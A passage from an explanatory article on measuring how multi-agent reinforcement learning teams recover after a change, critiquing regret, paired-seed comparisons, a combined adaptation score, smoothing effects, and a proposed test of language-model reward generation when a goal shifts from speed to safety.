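Regret has limits too. It depends on which policies the researcher includes, so adding a better sixth policy would raise the regret of all five. It also shrinks when no policy can perform well, as in the Pyrenees in harsh weather, so low regret can mean that the test was too hard to distinguish between policies.

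### Following performance over time

A single average does not show how performance changes over time. Fujimoto and colleagues illustrated this in 2024 with three hypothetical agents that all average 10 points while conditions get steadily worse. One stays level, one declines slowly, and one starts highest and ends lowest. They proposed running each trained team twice with the same random seeds, introducing the change halfway through one of the runs, and adding up the difference between the two runs from then on. This total directly measures the loss during recovery.

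The method was tested on five agents in a simulated power system. Replacing one or two of them with agents trained in another group had little effect, but replacing three caused a dramatic drop in performance. Replacing a single agent with an untrained one caused an even larger drop. The method assumes that performance would have stayed level without the change and that runs with the same seed are identical. Identical runs are easier to arrange in a simulator than in a real warehouse.

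Wibowo and colleagues break the response into smaller measures, all on a scale from 0 to 1 except the time. The immediate impact is the first score after the change minus the last one before it. They also record the lowest score, the score at the end, and the recovery time, which runs from the change until the score reaches a target after its lowest point. They combine these as

adaptation score = √(F × E) / [1 + (T/H)(1 − G)(1 − E)]

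F is the average after the change, moved part of the way towards the average before the change. E is the final score, T is the recovery time and H is the length of the period. G is the gain from the lowest score to the final score.

Because G reduces the penalty for slow recovery, a deeper collapse can raise the adaptation score. Suppose two agents each average 0.9 before the change and 0.5 after it, end at 0.6, and never reach the target. If the first agent's lowest score is 0.4 and the second's is 0.1, their adaptation scores are 0.47 and 0.51. This is a good reason to follow the researchers' recommendation to report the separate measures alongside the combined one.

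Smoothing can also distort the separate measures. The grid experiment averaged the success rate over the last 50 episodes, so the first episode after a change could move it by at most 1/50, or 0.02. When DQN's view shifted, the reported immediate impact was only −0.016, although its success rate later fell from 0.958 to a low of 0.168. The experiment also set the recovery target at 0.90 for every algorithm, so after a fall, A2C and PPO had to exceed their pre-change averages of 0.813 and 0.733 to count as recovered.

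Reaching a target once may not mean much if performance falls again. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026) therefore defines resilience by how long a team takes to recover and how long the recovery lasts. It measures both separately for the agents' beliefs and for their actions. In the warehouse, the robots might take five minutes to learn that medical orders now come first and another twenty to stop carrying the wrong shelves. Better messages could help them learn of the change sooner, but probably wouldn't shorten the twenty minutes they then take to act on it.

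### A proposed test: from speed to safety

Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue in *The End of Reward Engineering* that language models can replace hand-written reward functions by turning plain-language goals into rewards. They propose testing part of this claim by changing the goal itself, but they have not run the test.

A team first trains to maximise speed. At step 300,000 the operator announces that safety is now paramount, and the true objective becomes

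0.3 × speed + 0.7 × safety

The protocol compares five ways of setting the reward after the announcement:

- a language model's original reward, left unchanged;
- a language model that revises the reward every 50,000 steps;
- a language model that revises it whenever performance drops by more than 15%;
- a hand-written reward that an expert corrects perfectly and at once;
- a hand-written reward that an expert corrects after a simulated delay of 24 hours.

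The main scores are the number of episodes until the team regains 90% of its earlier performance, the area under the performance curve while the team adapts, and the human time required. Su and colleagues expect the third method to adapt about as fast as the perfect expert and much faster than the delayed expert.

The recovery target could be impossible to reach under the new objective. Suppose the team scores 0.9 on speed and 0.2 on safety. Its performance is 0.9 before the announcement and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 after it, and the target is 0.81. If the best possible policy under the new objective earns 0.75, even a perfectly adapted team never recovers. A better target would be the score of a team trained on the new objective from the start.

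The methods also receive different information. The perfect expert gets the exact weights, including 70% for safety, while the language model gets only the announcement "Safety is now paramount." A language model that chose 90% would have followed the instruction reasonably but could still score worse. The researchers could give every method the exact weights, or score each team over a range of weights that fit the announcement.

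The 24-hour delay also has no fixed length in episodes. A faster computer completes more training in a day, so the delayed expert would look worse on better hardware. Because the team retrains on each new reward, the protocol tests how quickly a training system can produce a new policy. To test whether a trained team can switch from speed to safety during a task, the protocol would need another condition in which the policy is frozen and the agents receive the new goal directly.
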